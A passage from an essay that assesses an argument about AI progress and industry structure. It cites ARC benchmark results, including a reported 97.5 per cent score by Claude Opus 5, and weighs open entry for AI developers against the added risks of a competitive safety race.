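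His technical evidence has held up less well. He argued that the gains from scaling up language models were running out, because the models scored only about 5 per cent on ARC, a test of abstract reasoning, while smaller programs using other methods had passed 20 per cent. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. Developers achieved this with new training methods as well as larger models, which fits his emphasis on exploration. But large companies made much of this progress, so exploration evidently didn't require a decentralised industry.

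His historical argument is still a reason to keep entry open, especially since Klinger and colleagues found that company researchers concentrate on fewer subjects than academics do. But more independent developers would also mean more competitors in the safety race, and in the racing model that usually raises the chance of disaster. Letting universities and small companies experiment with existing models would add variety with less risk than having more companies compete to build the most powerful ones.
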